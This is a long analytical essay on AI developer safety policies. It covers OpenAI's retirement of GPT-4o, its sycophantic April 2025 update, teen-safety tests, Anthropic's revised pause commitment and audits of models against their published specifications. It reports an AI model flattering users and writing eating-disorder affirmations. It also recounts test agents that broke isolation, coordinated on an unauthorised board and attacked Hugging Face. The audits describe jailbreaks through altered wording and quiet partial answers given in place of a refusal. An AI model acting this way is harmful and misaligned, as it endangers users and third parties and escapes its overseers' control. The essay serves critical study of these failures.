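Subscribers argue that they paid for a choice of models and that OpenAI took part of it away. One who cancelled had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). People had also spent months learning a model's quirks and adapting their prompts. OpenAI replaced the model without consulting them, and they had to repeat some of that work with its successor.

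John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, agreed that paying customers could reasonably expect some notice, but not that they could expect old models to stay available forever. He wrote that people who installed software on their own computers could keep an old version, but that cloud computing doesn't work that way. He is right about how it works, but users are objecting to the power this gives the seller. A better reason not to require permanent access is that a company would have to keep every old model running for a shrinking group of customers.

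A monthly subscription doesn't normally entitle anyone to the same product next year. The users' best claim is based on what Altman told them. He promised plenty of notice, and 15 days is hard to call plenty, particularly for people who kept paying because of the promise. In October he also said that paying adults would keep the model for now. These statements support a claim to more time, but not to keeping GPT-4o permanently.

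OpenAI responded to complaints by restoring the model within days and changing later ones. But it did not consult users beforehand, so they could influence the company only by protesting after it had acted.

### A model that people like and that may harm them

The developer's argument starts with how OpenAI made GPT-4o likeable. People involved in the work told the *Journal* that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the answers users preferred. People often prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this kind of training can teach a model to flatter. OpenAI withdrew one especially flattering update in April 2025, and families have since sued the company over deaths they connect with the model. If the training rewarded whatever pleased users, the fact that they liked the model is weak evidence that it was good for them.

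OpenAI asked clinicians to compare answers from GPT-4o and the October 2025 version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they found 42% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 in conversations that suggested emotional reliance, 39% fewer in those involving psychosis and other severe symptoms, and 52% fewer in those involving self-harm and suicide. The cases were deliberately hard, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

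The clinicians were also judging the answers, not their effects on users. In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people, and the model replies that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not to replace them. Clinicians may reasonably approve of that answer for the same reason a devoted GPT-4o user might call it cold.

This evidence supports the retirement in February 2026 much better than the removal in August 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a later test of emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers about 51% of the time and the October version about 98%. OpenAI had built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to do poorly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) also says that GPT-5 had already cut poor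 responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Still, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, it was moving attached users to a model whose handling of emotional reliance would soon need a great deal of improvement.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. That would be about a million of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025, though not all of them used GPT-4o and the signs are difficult to detect. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their heavy use may have increased their loneliness or resulted from it.

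Averages like these can't show that a particular user is wrong about his own life. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. She also thought some users would grieve for it as they would for a friend. A model's warmth can help one person and harm another, or help and harm the same person at different times.

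### When an adult's choice should give way

Altman's stated principle is to "treat adult users like adults", which he said in a post would sometimes include pushing back on them (TechRadar, *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*). In the same post, he wrote that most users could tell reality from role-play but a small percentage could not (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). In October 2025 he used the principle to justify allowing erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Users could fairly wonder why the principle lets adults choose erotica but not a warmer model.

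Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which overrides a choice that someone isn't making freely or with understanding, from hard paternalism, which overrides an informed choice for the person's own good. Soft paternalism is much easier to defend. If a user believes that strangers are putting thoughts into his head and the model agrees, his wish to keep talking to it should not decide whether he can. But a novelist who knows that GPT-4o flatters her and keeps using it because she likes its prose is making an ordinary, informed choice.

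Most attached users are probably somewhere between these two. Loving something doesn't make a person incompetent, and we usually let adults stay in relationships that we think are bad for them. But OpenAI's training helped produce the attachment, and a company has more reason to correct its product than a stranger has to interfere in someone's private life.

Overriding a user's choice is therefore most defensible when the likely harm is serious, the person's judgement seems impaired, and a milder measure would not work. Routing can meet these conditions because it can be limited to people who appear to be in crisis, which would leave the novelist unaffected. It meets them poorly if any mention of feelings triggers it or if users aren't told when it happens. Campaigners asked for a waiver that would let adults turn routing off. That would suit the novelist, but some people would sign it while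 well and need the protection after becoming unwell.

Retiring a model is a much less precise safeguard, because it takes the model from everyone to protect a few users. To justify it on safety grounds, OpenAI would need to show that routing and other safeguards had not contained the harm. Its officials apparently believed this, but OpenAI gave no evidence in its public notice. If it had retired the model only because few people used it, it would not have been overriding users' judgement about their own good, and would have owed them mainly fair notice.

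Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT may also have left some people with less protection. The model stayed available through the API, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were building their own versions with it. Those versions would not have had ChatGPT's routing or its reminders to take a break, and the people willing to build them are likely to be among the most attached to the model.

Losing a model can also hurt users. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who had an AI companion on GPT-4o, feared that removing the model could lead to suicides, though nobody has shown that it did. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison quoted in August 2025, argued that ChatGPT should be more careful with people who rely on it for advice, but that losing this support without warning could be painful. If OpenAI believes that people depend too much on a model, it has a strong reason to withdraw the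 model slowly.

### Notice, export and longer access

More notice would help people who use a model for work, because they could test a replacement and rewrite their prompts before the old model disappeared. Casey Newton of Platformer thought users should have at least several months' notice, unless a model posed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI gave some organisations longer than individuals, letting Business, Enterprise and Edu customers keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) until 3 April, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In May 2026 the company gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model release notes*.

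Advance notice does less to ease users' grief over losing a model. In August 2025, about 200 people in San Francisco attended a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, although Anthropic had given about two months' warning before shutting them off.

Exporting their chats would help some attached users. Lai cites earlier research on users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed. Some were able to recreate their companion on another service because they thought of it as portable. Many #Keep4o users didn't think of theirs that way. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. A saved chat history would preserve what Rui had said, but another model would continue the conversation differently. OpenAI may not be able to reproduce the character either. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that an OpenAI developer said a model's personality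 changes with random factors in each training run.

The campaigners proposed two main remedies that would preserve the model itself. They asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's text-only weights, which would let people keep the model permanently but would leave OpenAI unable to enforce its safeguards or withdraw it. They later proposed a paid legacy tier with a daily allowance starting at 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), or roughly 37,000 words. The fee could cover the cost of running the model. The allowance might limit the very heaviest use, though 37,000 words a day would still allow very long conversations.

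The safety objection would remain, because the campaigners want the model frozen, and a frozen GPT-4o would still tend to flatter users. OpenAI could offer the tier only to verified adults and visibly hand over conversations that showed signs of crisis. This might satisfy people who want the old model for fiction or familiar work. It would not satisfy those who want GPT-4o with them during a crisis, and a longer notice period would only postpone that disagreement.

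## Why critics say the policies protect people too little

The #Keep4o campaigners wanted OpenAI to leave their conversations alone, but other critics think it should have stepped in sooner. Child-safety groups, safety researchers, former employees and families who have lost children have argued that AI companies protect people too little. Some of their complaints are about Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

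### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

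OpenAI had tested the update before launch, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users had also tried it and seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but it had not yet made their work part of the launch process. Its safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, but this update could harm users who had no malicious intent.

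Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against good test results and happy users. It launched the update and later said this was the wrong call.

The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on users' approval, as the training had. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy under control. If people like flattery, both the reward and the trial favour a flattering model, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

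OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In a later explanation, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the later one to a good report on a system outage.

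OpenAI restored the old model within days and explained its mistake in unusual detail. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model could not undo any decisions users had already made on the flattering model's advice. The new tests also left gaps, since GPT-5 still handled emotional reliance poorly when it came out that August.

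### Lawsuits and long conversations

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him guidance on ending his life. According to the lawsuit, he told the chatbot that only it knew of his suicide attempts, and it thanked him for his trust (eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*). A Florida mother had already sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, KPUG reported.

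These are allegations, and it is hard to prove what part a chatbot played in a death. But OpenAI has admitted that its model's safety performance can degrade during long conversations, Gizmodo reported. People who confide in a chatbot for hours are the most exposed to this weakness. A test that sends one message and scores one answer would miss it, and so would a parent who tried a few alarming questions to see how ChatGPT responded.

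OpenAI responded with parental controls in September 2025 and with new tests. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The failure rate in ordinary conversations should be lower, but if ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of a million people, that would be 10,000 people a week. OpenAI could reply that many of them might otherwise have talked to nobody. Lawsuits can show that OpenAI failed to take a precaution it should have taken, but they can't settle whether the chatbot does more harm than good overall, because they can't show how many people it helped.

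In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and that its agreeable, engaging design reinforces delusions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). The second allegation goes further than the criticism of the April 2025 update. OpenAI treated that episode as a fault in one version, but the states say the problem is how the product works.

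### Late and missing alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

Child-safety groups had doubts about ChatGPT's parental controls from the start. An expert quoted by Consumer Reports said that the controls put the burden on parents to find and use the settings. A teenager could also get around the controls by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in. In November 2025 Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that rates technology for families, found that ChatGPT and its rivals Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all failed to respond properly to signs of common mental health conditions in young people.

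On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, protections that switch on automatically for users the company knows or suspects are 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer. The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, so the institute had no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

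The institute's most serious finding was that OpenAI sent no alerts to parents when testers posed as teenagers at risk. If a teenager's conversation suggests a serious risk such as suicide, OpenAI can notify a parent who has linked accounts. An employee reviews the conversation first, and the company aims to send the alert within an hour. The testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each one to a parent account, and wrote explicitly about self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder. Some of the conversations lasted an hour.

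Accounts with a longer history produced only four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks. OpenAI sent two alerts, one three hours after the first message that showed a crisis and the other three days after it. After the launch, OpenAI sent two more alerts for another account, both within an hour of testing on the subject. The institute concluded that alerts depend on how much worrying history an account has built up rather than on how serious a conversation is.

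OpenAI disputed this, telling the institute that alerts work only after two accounts have been linked for about three hours and that much of the testing took place too early. The institute found that only some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark. It stood by its conclusion and said it had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. That confirmation doesn't settle the dispute, because a feature can be fully launched while a particular pair of accounts is still in the three-hour waiting period.

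The delay is another possible explanation for the institute's results. An account with weeks of worrying history has also had weeks to finish linking, so comparing old accounts with new ones can't show whether the history or the delay explains the difference. New accounts that had been linked for more than three hours could help show which it was, but the institute's note on the dispute doesn't give their number. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who linked accounts because of a frightening conversation would have received no alerts for the next few hours. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment.

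### Fewer hotline numbers, more trusted adults

The institute also tested whether ChatGPT pointed teenagers towards help. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the test's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the same prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
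| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, 26% of the answers offered no crisis resource, the basis for the institute's widely reported finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four. The share that did offer one fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of only about six prompts that could easily be chance. The number of answers with a hotline fell by about 20, which is harder to dismiss as chance, especially as much of the drop came from a few subjects. On depression, the share of answers with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, but on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

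The institute acknowledges that these results don't show that the teen mode caused the changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September. Its clinical reviewers judged much of the advice after the launch to be sound, and in some areas better than before. But before the launch, almost all of ChatGPT's answers to crisis prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards only 13% did.

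OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period. If OpenAI was counting displays, the number could have risen because more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them mentioned a crisis. OpenAI would answer the institute better by reporting the share of serious conversations in which a hotline appeared.

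Some of the disagreement is about what OpenAI had promised. Parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor a teenager instead of just giving answers, but testers got around this by deleting a prefix from their message. The institute counted this as a failure, while OpenAI said it had made the feature flexible on purpose, after consulting teenagers and education experts. A parent who thought teenagers couldn't bypass Study Hours would still have been misled.

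### New limits on talk of violence

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced more restrictions that it planned to introduce over the following weeks. ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their questions looked harmless, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. It would also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT could end a chat if the user seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI might pause the account if this happened several times.

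OpenAI had reason to worry about doing too little. Earlier in the year, Altman had publicly apologised for not alerting police to disturbing chat logs connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. To judge whether the system works, readers would also need to know how many referrals the police took seriously and how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, which could include such figures.

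The Polish technology site CHIP welcomed the limits but said they came late, and suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted to protect itself from lawsuits. Even if so, the limits could still protect people. They also hinder people with good reasons to ask. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described training ChatGPT to distinguish dangerous talk of violence from fiction, history and news. But the new limit on past attacks applies regardless of a user's reason for asking, so a historian gets the same reduced answer as someone who admires the attacker. It may also do little to stop a determined attacker, because it covers details that people can find elsewhere online. The limit makes more sense as a way to avoid adding to attackers' notoriety, which is another of OpenAI's aims.

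### What age checks cost adults

A company can't give teenagers special protection unless it knows which users are teenagers. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used a model that predicts age from signals such as what people talk about and when they use ChatGPT. The institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, middle school and lockers. They said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved the accounts into the teen mode.

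OpenAI told Fried that it uses several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, with some extra protection in the meantime, so a seven-day test can't show that the system would never have worked. But two weeks is a long time to wait for the full protections when a child has already given their age.

OpenAI could decide faster whether a user is a teenager, but it would misjudge more adults. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults and the system wrongly classifies 1% of those adults as teenagers, nine million adults would have to accept a teenager's restrictions or prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Waiting for stronger evidence would reduce that number but leave more children in the adult version. A company faces the same kind of trade-off when it sets a safety classifier's threshold.

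Anthropic restricted Claude to adults in September 2026. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) collected reactions from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One user said he would cancel his subscription and "use an open model" if Anthropic asked for identification. Another pointed out that the company couldn't work out his full name and address from his chats but would get both from his ID. They were objecting to checks they expected but hadn't been through, and a few forum comments can't show how many customers would leave.

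Their objection is still a good one, because a company can know that someone is over 18 without knowing who they are. The AI Downside raises the possibility of a yes-or-no signal from the user's operating system. This would reveal much less than a passport scan, but it would depend on someone having set up the device honestly. Strict ID checks could also drive some teenagers to open models they can run themselves, with no parental alerts.

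### A weaker promise to pause

Critics of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* object that the company weakened a commitment when it became difficult to keep.

Under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements for them. In a 2024 revision, Anthropic restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. An escape clause in that version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protections.

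Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, gave competition a much larger role. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision to pause used to depend mainly on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough, but it now also depends on rivals' progress, which Anthropic doesn't control and has to estimate.

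Anthropic's main reason, as before, is that less careful developers could catch up during a pause, leaving it with less influence over how the industry behaves. The old rule was also becoming hard to apply, since the company could no longer easily tell whether its models had crossed some of its thresholds. Under the new policy, it publishes risk reports and plans for improving safety, so outsiders can at least see more of its reasoning.

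This is a serious argument, but rivals existed in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when a company doesn't want to. If three equally advanced companies all have inadequate safeguards and follow Anthropic's new rule, none has to pause, because none has a significant lead. Yet all of them might be safer if everyone paused. Anthropic would say this is why the whole industry needs common rules. Until such rules exist, however, its policy requires a pause only when Anthropic has a significant lead and would lose least by pausing. Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

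The headline went too far, because companies can still pause without having promised to. In September 2026 OpenAI suspended training of its most advanced models, according to Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*, though no agreement obliged its competitors to do the same. This shows that a leading company can stop for a while even in a close race, but not that Anthropic could stay paused for as long as a hard safety problem might take to solve.

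### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's suspension followed a series of incidents involving its agents. The best known began in July 2026, when agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the site where open-source developers share models and data.

METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that it involved about 1,200 agents. They should have been isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they didn't have to be hostile towards it to do so.

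The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, didn't discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore had to warn the open-source community itself.

The incident also exposed a gap in how people think about safety policies. Refusals, classifiers and trusted access mostly govern what customers can do with a model, but in this case no customer had asked for anything, and the victim had not agreed to take part in the test. After the breach, OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

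The break-in also gives open-source developers a reply to closed developers, who often argue against open models by saying that keeping a model on their own servers lets them control it. In this case, agents running on a closed developer's systems escaped that control and attacked a platform that open-source developers depend on. But the incident doesn't show that open models are safer, because someone could run similar agents with open weights, and no company could shut them all down.

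### What departing staff say

Most of these failures became public only after something had gone wrong. Employees can see problems earlier, and several have resigned over what they saw. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, resigned and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His team dissolved, and OpenAI disbanded an apparent successor in February 2026, according to Gizmodo.

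Later resignations had various causes. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI said ads would not influence answers, but she doubted the promise would last (Tech Brew, 2026). In March Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI's robotics team over a deal with the US Department of Defense (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, left in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

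These do not all support the same criticism. A person can object to a military contract and still think the company's safety tests are excellent. People who resign in protest are also more likely to publish essays than satisfied colleagues are, though some dissatisfied colleagues may keep quiet because they need their jobs.

David Robinson's testimony deserves more weight than most because it is specific and he was well placed to know. During his three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases. He announced his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

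Robinson mainly criticised OpenAI's culture, which he thought was too optimistic about solving problems as they arise. Under its practice of iterative deployment, the company releases a system, finds its problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this makes regular failures inevitable, and that they get worse as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes or reactors safe. He also called for new science to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

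OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). Its cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release days earlier supports this. OpenAI also said it was improving its monitoring, strengthening security in its test environments and working more with outside evaluators. These measures address some of the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face break-in, but not Robinson's point about expertise. OpenAI could easily rebut that point by naming staff who had worked in those industries.

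Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" in a post quoted by Mowshowitz. Miles Brundage, who left the company in 2024, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been a massive success because, if models are now too dangerous to scale much further, people found this out through iterative deployment.

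Brundage then clarified that he objected to companies releasing products with flaws they already knew about, not to learning from real use. The April 2025 update falls between the two, since testers sensed a problem that nobody had measured. An airport-style rule would probably have delayed that launch until someone had investigated, and might well have improved the isolation of the agents in July.

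But such methods have limits. Engineers understand in detail how a reactor can fail, whereas Robinson himself says nobody yet knows how to align AI models. Mowshowitz thinks Robinson's proposals would have been right for the models of six months earlier but will be inadequate for much more capable ones. Robinson doesn't expect the companies to make even these changes unprompted, and thinks stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies.

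## Does the systems' behaviour match what developers say?

Much of the evidence about safety policies comes from single cases, such as a screenshot or a resignation, and from figures that companies publish about themselves. Some researchers have sent models thousands of prompts and compared the answers with a statement of how the model should behave. Their audits suggest that models follow published rules most of the time but not reliably, and that a model's own description of its rules is a poor guide to its behaviour. Most of the models audited are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the kinds of mismatch the audits found.

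### Asking a model for its own rules

A user who wants to know what a chatbot will refuse may simply ask it. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested whether the reply is accurate. Mittal asked four models five questions about each of 45 kinds of sensitive request, including whether they refuse by default and what exceptions they make. A judge model then sorted the replies into types:

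- an absolute rule, under which the model always refuses
- a conditional rule, under which it refuses unless a stated condition holds
- an adaptive rule, which also depends on how the user frames the request

Mittal next sent each model a standard set of harmful requests in new conversations and checked whether the model's behaviour matched its rules. The set had 450 requests in plain wording and 9,000 altered versions, for example in dialect, with misspellings or in another language.

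| Model | Categories with an absolute rule, out of 45 | Average consistency with its stated rules | Plain requests refused | Altered requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

A consistency of 0.25 means that the model behaved in line with its stated rule about a quarter of the time, averaged across categories. Llama had the most absolute stated rules and the lowest consistency.

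The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable rule for 13 categories, and its score would fall to 0.57 if those counted as failures. GPT-4.1 mostly gave adaptive rules, which depend on phrasing, so violations are hard to detect. GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 77% of the altered requests, yet Mittal counted fewer than half as many violations for it as for DeepSeek-V3.1. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models tested, although Mittal calls the judge external to them. A second judge agreed with it on 87% of the rule types. Mittal accessed the models through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter blocked some prompts before the model could answer, and those blocks count as refusals by the model.

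Even a perfect version of this test could not show that a company had broken its policy, because a model's description of its rules is generated text that the developer has not approved. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, stated that it always refused requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when prompted to in Mittal's test. The post was harmless, and the stated rule was wrong. All four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories. A user who wants to know a company's policy should therefore read what the company has published instead of asking its chatbot.

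### Tests against published specifications

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' own rules. They took 118 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and a set of rules from Google, and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 prompts for each. They ran the prompts on 16 models from six developers. In the main comparison, a developer's model answered the prompts and then judged its own answers, on the principle that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by that developer's standards. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

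Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so failures were probably more common than in ordinary use. Claude's score therefore doesn't mean that it broke its constitution in about one conversation in five. The audit also used different rules and prompts for each of the three companies. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot, but the audit tested versions of Gemini, and this mismatch may partly explain Google's low score.

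Some of the failures were mistakes by the judges. One statement in OpenAI's document told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. The judges marked down several models for giving CPR instructions. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the rule's narrow wording and the judges' literal reading of it. Training a model to score better on that rule might make it less useful in an emergency.

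*SpecEval* also tested only single messages, so it could not detect failures that develop over a conversation. A later audit, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, uses adversarial conversations of several turns, which are closer to the long chats in which OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken. It also splits the specifications more finely, into 205 testable rules for Anthropic and 197 for OpenAI.

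In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI wrote the rules, so it is best placed to know what they meant, which might prevent mistakes like the one about CPR. But it also chooses the prompts and the standard for passing, so its results don't replace an outside audit.

### Tracking refusals over time

A single audit can't show whether a model changes after the test. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that reruns the same test about every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues and asked each model to repeat every article. They chose Wikipedia because its neutral style makes the subject the most likely cause of any refusal.

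Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's chatbot refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Dai and colleagues think the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 confirms OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 refuses less often.

The reasons stated in the refusals make this less clear. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned the article's length, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the refusal rates are nearly the same, at roughly 1.2% and 1.1%. However, length may not have been the real cause. It was the stated reason when GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, but the model repeated longer articles in more than 380 other instances.

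The rates also leave out answers that fail to do the task without openly refusing, such as those that only summarise, remove some passages or stop partway through. Dai and colleagues say such answers are increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. GPT-5's lower refusal rate may therefore be partly due to answers of this kind, which were not counted.

The repeated tests were more informative about unannounced changes. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles on abortion that it had previously repeated, which raised its refusal rate in that category from 0% to 20%. These percentages are based on very few articles, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Dai and colleagues therefore sent some of the abortion articles to GPT-4.1, whose refusals had also risen, 100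 more times each. It openly refused the main article on abortion 88 times, and it refused an article on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had never refused that article in the regular tests.

They concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. They could only speculate about the reason, but noted that Texas passed a bill on abortion pills in the same week. The timing is weak evidence of political pressure, because the system tracks 52 categories of social issues and at least one of them is in the news almost every week.

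### Why a published rate and a user's experience can both be accurate

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, 3% of them about biology, and its classifier flags 95% of the biology sessions and nothing else. It flags 28,500 sessions, or 2.85% of the total. The company can truthfully report that more than 97% of sessions are unaffected, even if a biologist correctly reports that about 19 of their 20 biology sessions were flagged.

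The two figures differ because the company divides by all sessions, while the biologist divides by her own. Anthropic's launch figure for fallbacks in Fable 5 was also a share of all sessions. The same effect was measured in the Wikipedia tests, where DeepSeek's chatbot refused about 2.5% of articles in English overall, but about 31% of those on subjects that Chinese authorities heavily censor.

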